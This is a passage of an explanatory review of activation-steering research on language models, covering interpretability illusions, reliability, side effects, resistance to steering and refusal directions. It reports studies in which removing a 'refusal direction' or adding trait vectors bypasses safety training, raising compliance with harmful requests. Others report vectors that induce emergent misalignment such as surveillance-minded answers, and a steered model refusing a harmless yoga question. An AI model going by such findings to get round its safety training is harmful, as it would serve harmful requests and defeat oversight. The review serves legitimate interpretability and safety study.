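| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

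A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name overtook the right one on average. Copying the whole feed-forward layer slightly increased the right name's lead, but copying a single direction within it cut that lead by nearly half. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. When they did the same in the residual stream, most of the effect remained.

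This is somewhat reassuring for steering, which usually acts on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, though not immune. A difference in means also comes from natural activations, whereas a numerical search can return any direction that produces the desired output.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see a direction that works by an unexpected route as a discovery about how the network represents information. They also point out that natural activations generally vary in some directions that don't affect later parts of the network, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part too.

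To show this, they apply the test used on GPT-2 to the copying network's third hidden number, which everyone agrees is the real mechanism. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but copying along the remainder alone moves it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the effect. The genuine direction therefore fails the test.

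That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The original test scales it back to length 1, which restores the full effect and brings the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the failure worse. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 now passes too, because both directions reduce to the same one, (0, 2, 1), once their disconnected parts are removed. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the real mechanism from the misleading one in this network, though not for quite the reason they give. In GPT-2 the feed-forward layer writes 768 numbers to the stream instead of one, so two directions need not end up the same and the test can be more informative.

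Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that flipping 4.2% of answers is a failed search, not a convincing false success. GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right, and they often see success rates around 85% when the method works. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model can contribute to the same task, so a part that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely flips the answer by itself. That seems reasonable, but a researcher who saw only 4.2% of answers flip would probably not claim to have found where the model stores name order.

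Both sides agree that the edit changes the output and that the geometry is real, but they disagree about whether a pathway that needs an edit to become active belongs in an explanation of the model. Giving the whole feed-forward layer its natural value from the other run doesn't move the answer towards the other name, and that result is hard to dismiss for someone who wants to know how GPT-2 normally handles these sentences.

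### Does a vector reveal a behaviour or create it?

If adding a vector makes a model write like a pirate, the model must already have contained some information about how pirates talk, because the vector contains no list of words. But this doesn't show that the model had any tendency to write that way before, since the vector may have created the tendency.

Vectors optimised on a single example make this easier to see, since one example contains so little. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (Dunefsky, 2025) tests whether a steering vector can have the same effect. Dunefsky optimised four vectors on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each to favour one piece of harmful code in one example, and then asked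 the steered model open-ended questions unrelated to code.

All four vectors made harmful answers much more common, though many answers remained harmless. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used words beginning with "surveil" in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and in none without the vectors.

A single piece of code contains no information about how a tyrant governs, so the model must have supplied the connection between harmful code and harmful politics. The experiment therefore shows that the model already associated different kinds of bad behaviour with each other. It gives no evidence that the unsteered model was suppressing a wish to put people under surveillance.

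The experiment also doesn't identify a single direction for misalignment. The four vectors had cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.37, with a median of 0.27. These values are well above the near-zero similarity expected of random vectors in 5,120 dimensions, but the vectors are still mostly different. A fifth vector, which Dunefsky optimised on a hostile sentence instead of code, had similarities of only about 0.1 to the other four. Several fairly distinct vectors therefore had similar broad effects, as the algebra in the previous example allows.

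Steering strength changed the kind of behaviour as well as the amount. With one vector, moderate steering produced answers about suppressing dissent, while stronger steering produced code and talk of hacking, which was closer to the original example. Dunefsky suggests, in what he calls an extremely speculative explanation, that only the general part of the vector fits the conversation at low strength, and that the vector overrides the conversation at high strength. A researcher who tested only one strength would have described this vector either as a general one for harmful behaviour or as a narrow one for hacking.

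### Steering along a curve

One response to these problems is to keep the edited activation among those the model produces naturally. Adding a vector moves the activation in a straight line, but natural activations may not lie along that line.

For example, when Llama 3.1 8B answers weekday questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", the average activations for the seven answers lie roughly on a loop, in the order of the week. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only about 22% of the radius from the centre, where no ordinary weekday question produces an activation.

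In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through such averages for weekdays, months, letters and ages, and moved the activation along the curve. They also fitted a curve to the model's answers, treating each answer as a set of probabilities. When the correct answer is Friday, for instance, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some to Thursday and Saturday.

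If the curve through the activations reflects how the model organises these concepts, distances along it should match distances along the curve of answers. They did, and they matched much better than straight-line distances did.

| Concept | Correlation using distance along the curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
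| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The researchers then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between one concept and another. Along the curve, the answer moved through neighbouring values in order, such as from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any single value.

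This is strong evidence that the shape of the natural activations affects how the model uses them. It's less clear how far the method extends. Weekdays and ages have a known order and a definite answer for each value, so there is a curve to fit, but it's much harder to say what the intermediate points would be for honesty or formality. The main experiments also intervened at layer 28 of 32, where the model may already have worked out most of its answer. They show that a researcher can move smoothly between natural answers, but they don't test whether earlier layers store a value that the model later uses in its computation.

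### Choosing the activations to build from

The other remedy still steers along a straight line but changes where the vector comes from. Researchers often record activations from text that already shows the behaviour they want. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, recorded theirs at the answer letter, once it was in the text. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) suspected that activations from just before the model produces the behaviour would be a better source.

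They tested three instruction-tuned models on four kinds of steering: mentioning something such as cats or coffee, writing in a certain style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. They added the vector the same way each time and varied only the text and token positions it came from. A steered answer counted as a success if an automatic judge found that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

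Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any answer, succeeded 48% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over finished answers that showed the behaviour succeeded 20% of the time. The prompt vectors did better in all three models.

Averages over a prompt and answer together did fairly well, at 43%, which seems to count against the idea. Ye and colleagues suggest that some positions in the middle of an answer also come just before more of the same behaviour, as when a model has written one emoji and is about to write another. To test this, they took a direction from activations just before the behaviour and removed it from the prompt-and-answer vectors, and success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points. They also tried tasks that are complete once the answer appears, such as giving the opposite of a word, and found that activations from before the answer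 worked far better.

Even a well-chosen activation contains a lot besides the target. Suppose a prompt tells the model to talk about dogs and ends with the unfinished answer "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at the last word reflects the instruction about dogs, but also the topic of stress and the need for a noun next. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the same ending without the instruction or any examples about dogs and subtracted that activation, a method they call tail subtraction. For simple averages in Gemma-2-9B-IT, success rose from 29% with no subtraction to 60% with ordinary contrasting prompts and 86% with tail subtraction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 17%, 35% and 55%.

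These are the best results over a range of layers and strengths, so a user who picks a single setting in advance may not get results this good. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another, vectors from just before the answer still did better than those from finished answers.

Tail subtraction makes it less likely that a vector's effect comes from the topic or wording of the prompts, which helps both research and control. But a higher success rate only measures behaviour, so it doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested also came from the last token before the answer, and they worked only at many times the natural scale.

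## How reliable and how specific are steering effects, and what does a failure show?

The success rates and margins in these experiments are averages, and an average can rise even when many prompts move the wrong way. Suppose a researcher tests a formality vector on five prompts, and the model moves towards the formal answer by 4, 3, 2, −1 and −3. The average change is +1, but the vector made the model less formal on two of the five prompts.

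### Prompts that move the wrong way

In 2024, Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that Panickssery and colleagues' method worked well for some behaviours and badly for others, and that on about a third of prompts it pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found the same proportion in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) and looked for the cause.

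One study tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude of an AI assistant. For each set, the researchers built a vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13, and tested it on 500 others. They measured how much steering changed the difference between the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour and its score for the other answer.

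Between 3% and 50% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the set. If the effects followed a bell curve, a share of one third would mean that the average effect was 0.43 times the standard deviation, so the variation between prompts would be more than twice as large as the average effect. A move in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer, because an option that starts out much more probable than the others can become slightly less probable and still be chosen.

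Braun and colleagues also tested seven formats for the training prompts, for example with or without the answer letter, instructions or worked examples. Vectors from all seven formats had a positive effect on average, and no format was clearly the best, even though vectors built from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. The effect depended more on the behaviour being steered than on the prompt format. Ye and colleagues found large differences between sources of activations, but they scored free text, where a vector has to influence many tokens rather than one answer letter.

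#### What predicts success

Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. The first is how closely the activation differences from individual pairs align. Suppose one behaviour gives the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), and another gives (1, 4) and (1, −4). The averages, (4, 0) and (1, 0), point the same way. But the cosine similarity between each difference and its average is 0.97 for the first behaviour and only 0.24 for the second, so the second average is a poor match for either pair.

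The other measurement is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two groups' averages. For behaviours that were easy to steer, the positive and negative examples formed two tight clusters along this line, and for the others the two sets overlapped.

The link between agreement and effect size is partly arithmetic. When pairs disagree, their differences partly cancel, so the average vector is shorter and adding it once changes the model's activations less. In the example above, the second vector is a quarter as long as the first. But vector length can't explain why steering has the opposite effect on some prompts, and high agreement also predicted fewer of those. The results cover only multiple-choice questions, one model and one way of making vectors.

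#### Why one vector suits some prompts better than others

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such measurements have not predicted success consistently in other settings. It argues that even a good vector will suit some prompts better than others, because concepts overlap. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and pushing along one will also push along others.

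In one account, the central axis for a single prompt is the line of the ideal change, which takes the model from its current state to one that gives a fluent answer showing the concept. On this account, the change is a sum of contributions from many concepts, and the parts of those contributions at right angles to the axis cancel out. For example, if the target concept contributes (2, 1) and all the others together contribute (2, −1), the sum is (4, 0), which lies along the axis.

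A vector averaged over other prompts will usually point slightly off the axis. The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) are off by the same angle, but the first tilts towards the target concept and the second towards competing concepts. According to Gao and colleagues, the first kind of error helps the concept appear, and the second delays or suppresses it. In a real model, a vector can deviate from the axis in many directions, which they summarise with a plane perpendicular to the axis, divided into favourable and unfavourable sectors. The axis and the plane give the cylinder its name.

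They also argue that researchers can estimate how far a vector deviates from the axis but not which sector it falls into, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis. They report supporting evidence from 100 concepts and several models. The account explains how two vectors that seem equally well aligned can have different effects. It is less useful for deciding whether to steer a particular prompt, since finding the axis requires a state that already produces the desired answer.

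Steering effects also vary with strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), which covers 150 concepts and 50 prompts on three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, the range of strengths that worked differed between concepts, prompts and methods. In two of the models, vectors taken from probes needed about 20 times the strength setting of difference-in-means vectors for a similar effect. Surface features such as emoji and punctuation were harder to steer than more abstract concepts. Some prompts also produced the target without steering. For example, a request for a summary of an academic paper produced an academic tone when that was the target. A success rate therefore means little without the unsteered rate for comparison.

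### Same-size controls

A vector can work on nearly every prompt and still not be specific, because any long enough vector added to an activation might happen to make the answer the researcher is looking for more likely. Researchers therefore also test control vectors of the same length that point in other directions.

What the control can rule out depends on where its direction comes from.

| Control direction | What it has in common with the vector under test | What the researcher can rule out if it fails |
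|---|---|---|
| Random | Length | Any disturbance of this size would work |
| Difference between two random halves of the same prompts | Length and source prompts | Any direction in which these prompts vary would work |
| Vector for another concept, made by the same recipe | Length and recipe | Any vector made this way would work |

A random direction is the easiest of these to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any direction chosen in advance is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, so it barely overlaps with any given direction the model uses. A vector for another concept is harder to beat because it comes from real activations and will contain much of what such vectors tend to have in common.

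In Shih and colleagues' tests of function vectors, the Spanish vector in Llama beat every control, while the past-tense vector in Qwen beat only the random one.

Shih and colleagues tested whether the Qwen vector carries something general, such as a signal to give whichever answer is correct. They kept the task the same and changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The effect of steering did not reverse to match, and part of it stayed attached to the same literal label. This counts against a general signal for correctness and suggests that the vectors partly favour particular words.

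### When a vector for one trait changes refusal

A vector can also be unspecific in the sense that it changes behaviours nobody meant to change. If r is a direction of length 1 for some other property, then adding αv changes the activation's component along r by

α × (length of v) × (cosine similarity of v and r)

Suppose a formality vector has length 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a direction for long answers. Adding it once to the model's activations also moves them by 1 along the long-answer direction, so the model may become wordier as well as more formal.

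In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of overlap with refusal. They made vectors for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination, none explicitly about refusal, and added them to six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave the models harmful requests from a public test set, with and without simple known attacks, and measured how often the models complied.

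Steering raised this success rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. The abstract gives both figures as percentages, but Li and colleagues calculated them by subtracting one rate from another. Without an attack, the changes were typically below 15 points. A lower rate isn't always an improvement, because a model also complies less often when it becomes incoherent or refuses everything.

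Some results are intuitive, such as a sycophancy vector making models more compliant, but others are not, such as a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowering the success rate of attacks. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to each vector's overlap with the refusal direction, which researchers find by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Vectors tended to strengthen refusal when they pointed along this direction and weaken it when they pointed against it. Under one kind of attack, the correlation between overlap and the effect on the success rate was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models. In the smallest, Qwen 3B, it was 0.15, with no sign of a relationship.

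These correlations are very high, but judging by the reported p-values, each seems to rest on only about nine vectors. Li and colleagues provide better evidence by removing the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction. This consistently reduced the vector's effect on the success rate, as expected if the overlap was causing that effect.

They also found that a given amount of overlap had a larger effect in the bigger Qwen models, and concluded that these models are more sensitive to it. The difference could instead come from the length of the steering vectors. Cosine similarity leaves out length, so by the formula above, the same overlap would move the bigger models' activations further along the refusal direction if their steering vectors were longer.

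Overlap with a single direction only partly explains why steering weakens refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that isolating the harmful part of a vector requires going beyond any single known direction, but that this part can be separated from the part that produces the intended behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues found that even random directions can weaken refusal, so attributing weakened refusal to a trait also requires a control using a random vector of the same size.

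### Side effects on everything else

Refusal is one of many things that steering can change by accident. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a test suite called SteerScope to measure a wide range of side effects together. It has 15 measures. One scores how clearly an answer shows the target concept. Eleven cover side effects:

- fluency
- language understanding, general knowledge and mathematics
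- whether an answer addresses the request, and whether it follows exact instructions
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones
- two measures of social bias
- truthfulness

The last three measures show whether the method's effect carries over to prompts in other languages, how many training examples the method needs, and how much it depends on which examples it gets.

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tried a range of strengths for each method that allowed it, because comparing methods at one setting can favour whichever is gentler there. In general, stronger steering towards the target came with more side effects. Any method that changed activations and produced more of the target concept than a baseline that asks for it in the prompt also caused more side effects overall.

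The plain difference in means did poorly. On the smaller model it raised the concept score by 0.31 but lowered fluency by 0.26 and relevance to the request by 0.27, all on scales from 0 to 2, so each loss was nearly as large as the gain. Methods that learn their intervention by training generally had a better balance of gains and losses. The most effective one raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered fluency by only 0.07, although relevance still fell by 0.48.

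Side effects also tended to be worse on unfamiliar prompts. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference-in-means method had almost the same effect on the target behaviour, but its damage to fluency and relevance more than doubled. Of the 13 methods they compared this way, 11 damaged relevance more in the other languages and 9 damaged fluency more. A developer who checked only whether the target behaviour carried over would miss this extra damage.

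Weak steering sometimes improved a score unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that at least some side effects come from overlap between concepts, as with refusal, rather than from general damage to the model.

The combined score for side effects gives each of the 11 measures equal weight, so it could hide a serious loss of safety if the other ten changed little. Yang and colleagues recommend looking at the measures separately, and the ranking of methods differs from one measure to another. They also intervened mainly at layer 20, in two fairly small models, and used another language model to judge the answers.

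Steering can make a model's answers more alike, which tests that look at answers one at a time cannot detect. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared whole sets of steered answers and found that they became more alike as steering got stronger in seven of eight combinations of model and target behaviour. Variety within single answers fell less. A formality vector might therefore produce a formal, fluent reply to every email but use much the same phrases in each.

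### What a null result can mean

If a probe finds a feature in a model's activations but adding the corresponding vector doesn't change the behaviour, the model may not use the feature for that behaviour. Alternatively, the vector may be a poor one, or the model may compensate for the change.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the feature here | Use the same vector on a task that clearly depends on the feature | The vector works there but not on the original task |
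| The vector, layer or strength is wrong | Try other vectors, layers and strengths | Another choice changes the behaviour |
| The model compensates | Follow the change through later layers and through the whole answer | The effect appears at first and then fades |

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a detailed null result. They studied the realization effect, in which people tend to take more risks after a loss that is still on paper, such as a fall in the value of shares they hold, than after one they have settled. They wanted to know whether a language model represents the difference between paper and settled outcomes, and whether that representation affects how much risk it takes.

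They wrote 756 matched pairs of prompts, each with a settled version and a paper version, and computed the difference in mean activations between the two versions at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction than the paper version, compared with 81% of the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment decision.

Then they added the direction while the model answered 648 of these decision prompts, giving a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. They used four strengths towards "settled" and one towards "paper". At every strength, the median change in both answers was zero. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered towards "paper". Within matched pairs, the size of the difference along the direction was almost uncorrelated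 with the difference in wagers (0.07) or in risk ratings (0.001).

Walsh and Barkett think the model most likely represents whether an outcome is settled but doesn't connect this to choosing a number. They argue that the vector wasn't too weak, because reversing the sign of even a weak vector should reverse its effect. That would be convincing if the small changes were real effects, but Walsh and Barkett give no margins of error. The changes could be random variation around zero, which wouldn't reverse with the sign either.

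As a positive control, they asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper, a question that ought to depend on this feature. Steering in one direction raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to only 20%, and steering in the other lowered it to 12%. Even without steering, the model was right 52% of the time, about as often as guessing. The control also used a slightly different version of the vector, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Since the vector barely changed even these answers, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature when choosing them.

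The steering strengths were modest compared with those in other studies. They ran from 50 to 150, while the settled and paper versions of the decision prompts differed by about 137 along the direction. If both figures use the same unit of length, the steering ranged from about a third of the natural scale to slightly above it. Shih and colleagues' function vectors also did almost nothing at natural scale, so a much larger vector might have changed the wagers here, though not necessarily through a mechanism the model normally uses.

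About a quarter of the prompts gave no usable comparison, often because the model didn't reply with exactly two whole numbers. If steering changes which answers are readable, the usable ones may not represent the rest. Walsh and Barkett checked the answers that followed the format exactly and found the same pattern. They acknowledge that their result is specific to one model and one layer, with the vector added only at the last token.

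### Models that recover from steering

A model can also respond to a vector and then undo the effect. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards human body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, although the steering was still on.

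They tested five models on 38 questions of this kind, steering with sparse autoencoder directions unrelated to the question. For each direction, they chose a strength at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart.

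Recovery is therefore rare, even in the model that recovers most often. But the figures include only explicit restarts, so they would miss any case where a model returned to the question without comment. The restarts also occurred mainly at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the output too repetitive for the model to recover.

#### What triggers the recovery

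The model might restart its answer because it detects something wrong with its activations, or because the text has gone off topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the unsteered model an answer that already began off topic. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. Given the same kind of opening, the steered model tried in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded. So the restart seems to be mainly a response to the text, and steering makes it harder.

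Once a steered model has corrected itself, the relevant sentences it writes make further relevant sentences more likely, which helps it stay on topic. McKenzie and colleagues therefore compared text written after a natural correction with text that continued from an equally long on-topic opening. Under the same steering, the natural corrections led to 2.1 times as much improvement. The text already written seems to explain about half of the recovery, and something else in the model's state must explain the rest.

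The researchers also found 26 sparse autoencoder features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features didn't reduce it. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recovery happens without them.

Restarts rose much more, to 31.7%, when the prompt simply told the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the corrections were no more successful than before, so a model can evidently learn the wording of a correction without getting better at correcting itself.

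A model could notice that someone has altered its activations and still be unable to resist the change, so detection and recovery are different abilities. McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Lindsey (2025) suggesting that models can sometimes detect such changes, but they consider it unclear how much this awareness affects what a model then writes.

Because a model can recover from steering partway through an answer, a score for the whole answer isn't enough to interpret a failed experiment. An answer that goes off topic for two sentences and then returns may count as a failure of steering, even though the vector clearly affected the model. Recovery is also a problem for developers who rely on steering for safety, because a model that resists unwanted steering may resist theirs as well.

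### Are larger models easier to steer?

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to steer, as one might expect if they recover more often. In a February 2026 paper in *Science*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested 512 concepts and found larger models more steerable. Their preprint, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), describes adding a vector after every layer of language models with 8, 9 or 70 billion parameters.

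*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives similar evidence for much smaller language models, from the Pythia family. The number of steerable groups of concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 2.8 billion, then stayed at 9 at 6.9 billion. The study counts a group as steerable if it passes a threshold on a score that predicts steering success, so these counts don't directly measure successful steering. But the average measured effect also grew, to about 3.4 times its initial size.

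The informal post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports the opposite for Gemma 3. Its author tried to make models of several sizes answer "owl" to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?", though a caracara is a falcon. The vector came from two versions of one sentence, one ending in "owl" and the other in "hawk". At some steering strengths, the smaller models answered "owl" and could still solve simple programming problems. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tested only on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

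The two sides differ in what they tried to make the models do. A model can talk about a concept or take on a style in many ways without contradicting anything it has learned, but naming the wrong bird requires one particular answer that does contradict a learned fact. In the comments, the post's author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers, which would make those facts harder to override without making the models harder to steer in general. The author also admits they may not be very good at steering.

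The methods also differed greatly. Beaglehole and colleagues steered at every layer, while the Gemma test used one contrasting pair of words per question and only a few questions. A better vector might well have worked on the larger Gemma models.

But steering at every layer doesn't guarantee that larger models will do better. Deshpande and colleagues also steered at every layer, using four kinds of vector, including the kind Beaglehole and colleagues developed. They compared OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four faults: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source text. On their main score, which combined success with coherence and variety, the smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 comparisons and the larger one in 2, with no clear difference in the rest. The smaller model was also ahead on average on success alone.

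All four targets are faults that developers usually train models to avoid, so a larger model might resist them because its training worked better, not because it is larger. The study tested only two models from one family, so its results can't separate the effects of training and size. McKenzie and colleagues' results on recovery have the same problem, since their 70-billion-parameter model differs from the others in both training and size.

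The Gemma post uses false facts to imitate safety testing, where researchers use steering to try to make a model treat a test as real. But its author suspects that overriding a clear, known fact may do more damage than overriding an uncertain inference, such as whether the model is in a test.

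## What do the refusal experiments show about safety training?

If a model stops refusing when a researcher removes a direction from its activations, she has shown that its refusals depended on that direction and has also bypassed its safety training. People have drawn conclusions from this experiment about what safety training does to a model, but only some of them follow from the evidence.

### A direction that makes models refuse

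In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, and kept one vector that changed refusal effectively while changing little else.

They then added the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. Chat models almost never refuse such instructions, but with the vector added, these models did. For example, when asked to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B would ordinarily start with flexibility and strength. The steered model declined to discuss the benefits "as it can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and warned that the poses can strain the body.

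Removing the direction had the opposite effect, and the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

The direction was sufficient for refusal and necessary for most of it. This result is stronger than many steering results because the vector induced refusal at natural scale, while the function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested did almost nothing at that scale.

Some evidence also suggests that the direction matters when nobody edits the activations. In the smallest model, activations had a large component along the direction for harmful requests and a small one for harmless requests. When Arditi and colleagues appended a string of text that made the model comply with harmful requests, the component fell to about the level for harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left it high. This test covered only one model and one string.

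The experiments don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger instead. The yoga answer fits either reading, since the vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or made it refuse and then produce a reason for refusing.

The result may also depend on the kind of model. The chat models in these experiments answered directly, whereas reasoning models first write out a chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studies a reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and reports that the chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal.

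### Is it really a single direction?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched numerically for other directions with the same effects. Adding a direction more strongly had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones.

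A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions in which no direction has a negative weight. With basic directions b₁ and b₂, it contains every vector

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least 0 and not both 0

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five basic directions in every model they tested. They drew 256 directions at random from each cone, and these generally changed refusal too. As they added dimensions, though, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models, so "up to five" is only a rough count of the ways a model can represent refusal.

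#### How one can be enough when there are several

A simple model shows how changing one direction can be enough to change whether a model refuses, even though several directions affect refusal. Suppose the model's activations have two numbers, and it refuses whenever their sum is greater than 5. A harmful request gives (4, 3), with a sum of 7, so the model refuses. A harmless request gives (1, 1), with a sum of 2, so the model answers. The table shows the effect of removing various directions from the activations for the harmful request, or adding a vector of length 4 to those for the harmless one.

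| Direction | Sum on the harmful request after removal | Sum on the harmless request after addition |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 7.7 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 7 | 2 |

Removing any one of the top three directions stops the refusal, and adding any one causes it. A researcher who had found only (1, 0) could correctly report that it was necessary and sufficient for these requests, but not that it was the model's only refusal direction. Every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) also works, and together they form a cone. The last direction does nothing because its two parts cancel, which is why a cone excludes negative weights.

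Arditi and colleagues showed that intervening on a single direction is enough to control refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that intervening on other directions also works. The results conflict only if "mediated by a single direction" means that no other direction would work, which Arditi and colleagues didn't test.

#### Are they separate mechanisms?

Finding a cone of refusal directions doesn't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because the simple model has such a cone but only one rule for refusing. Showing that two directions are perpendicular isn't enough either. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers, because those layers combine information from both.

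They therefore looked for directions that pass a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other just as strongly expressed in the activations at every layer examined. They found several, although each new one tended to affect refusal less than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together affected refusal more than removing one, which suggests that the directions carry different parts of the refusal signal.

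Directions found by numerical search might work only through a dormant pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. Wollschläger and colleagues give some evidence against this. They found text that lowered the expression of one of the independent directions on harmful requests and made the model comply more often. The direction's expression can therefore change in response to input, not just through direct edits.

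These results are good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal. They don't show that the model makes several separate decisions, since independent signals could still feed into one sum, as in the simple model. All the searches also aimed at the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues say may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

### Different reasons for refusing

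Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with danger, such as a request to summarise an attachment that isn't there or to say what they had for breakfast. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Six concerned safety, content rules or professional advice, two concerned things a model can't do, two concerned incomplete or ambiguous requests, and one concerned harmless requests that a model refuses by mistake.

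In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for refusals based on safety and content rules were more similar to each other than to those for refusals based on missing information or abilities. However, steering along any of these directions usually made the model refuse almost everything.

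Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts, half of which a model should refuse and half of which it should answer. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. At the steering strengths they report, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer, depending on the steering direction. Steering made the model much more likely to refuse but no better at distinguishing the two groups.

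When a model refuses nearly everything, two directions can't differ much in how often they cause refusal. Joad and colleagues also tried lower strengths, where the directions unrelated to safety took effect slightly more gradually but followed the same pattern. Even at the reported strengths, the direction for incomplete requests did not always make the model refuse nearly everything. In Qwen 7B it had essentially no effect, leaving refusals at 50% and 47% in the two groups, and in Llama 3 8B it raised them to only 65% and 70%.

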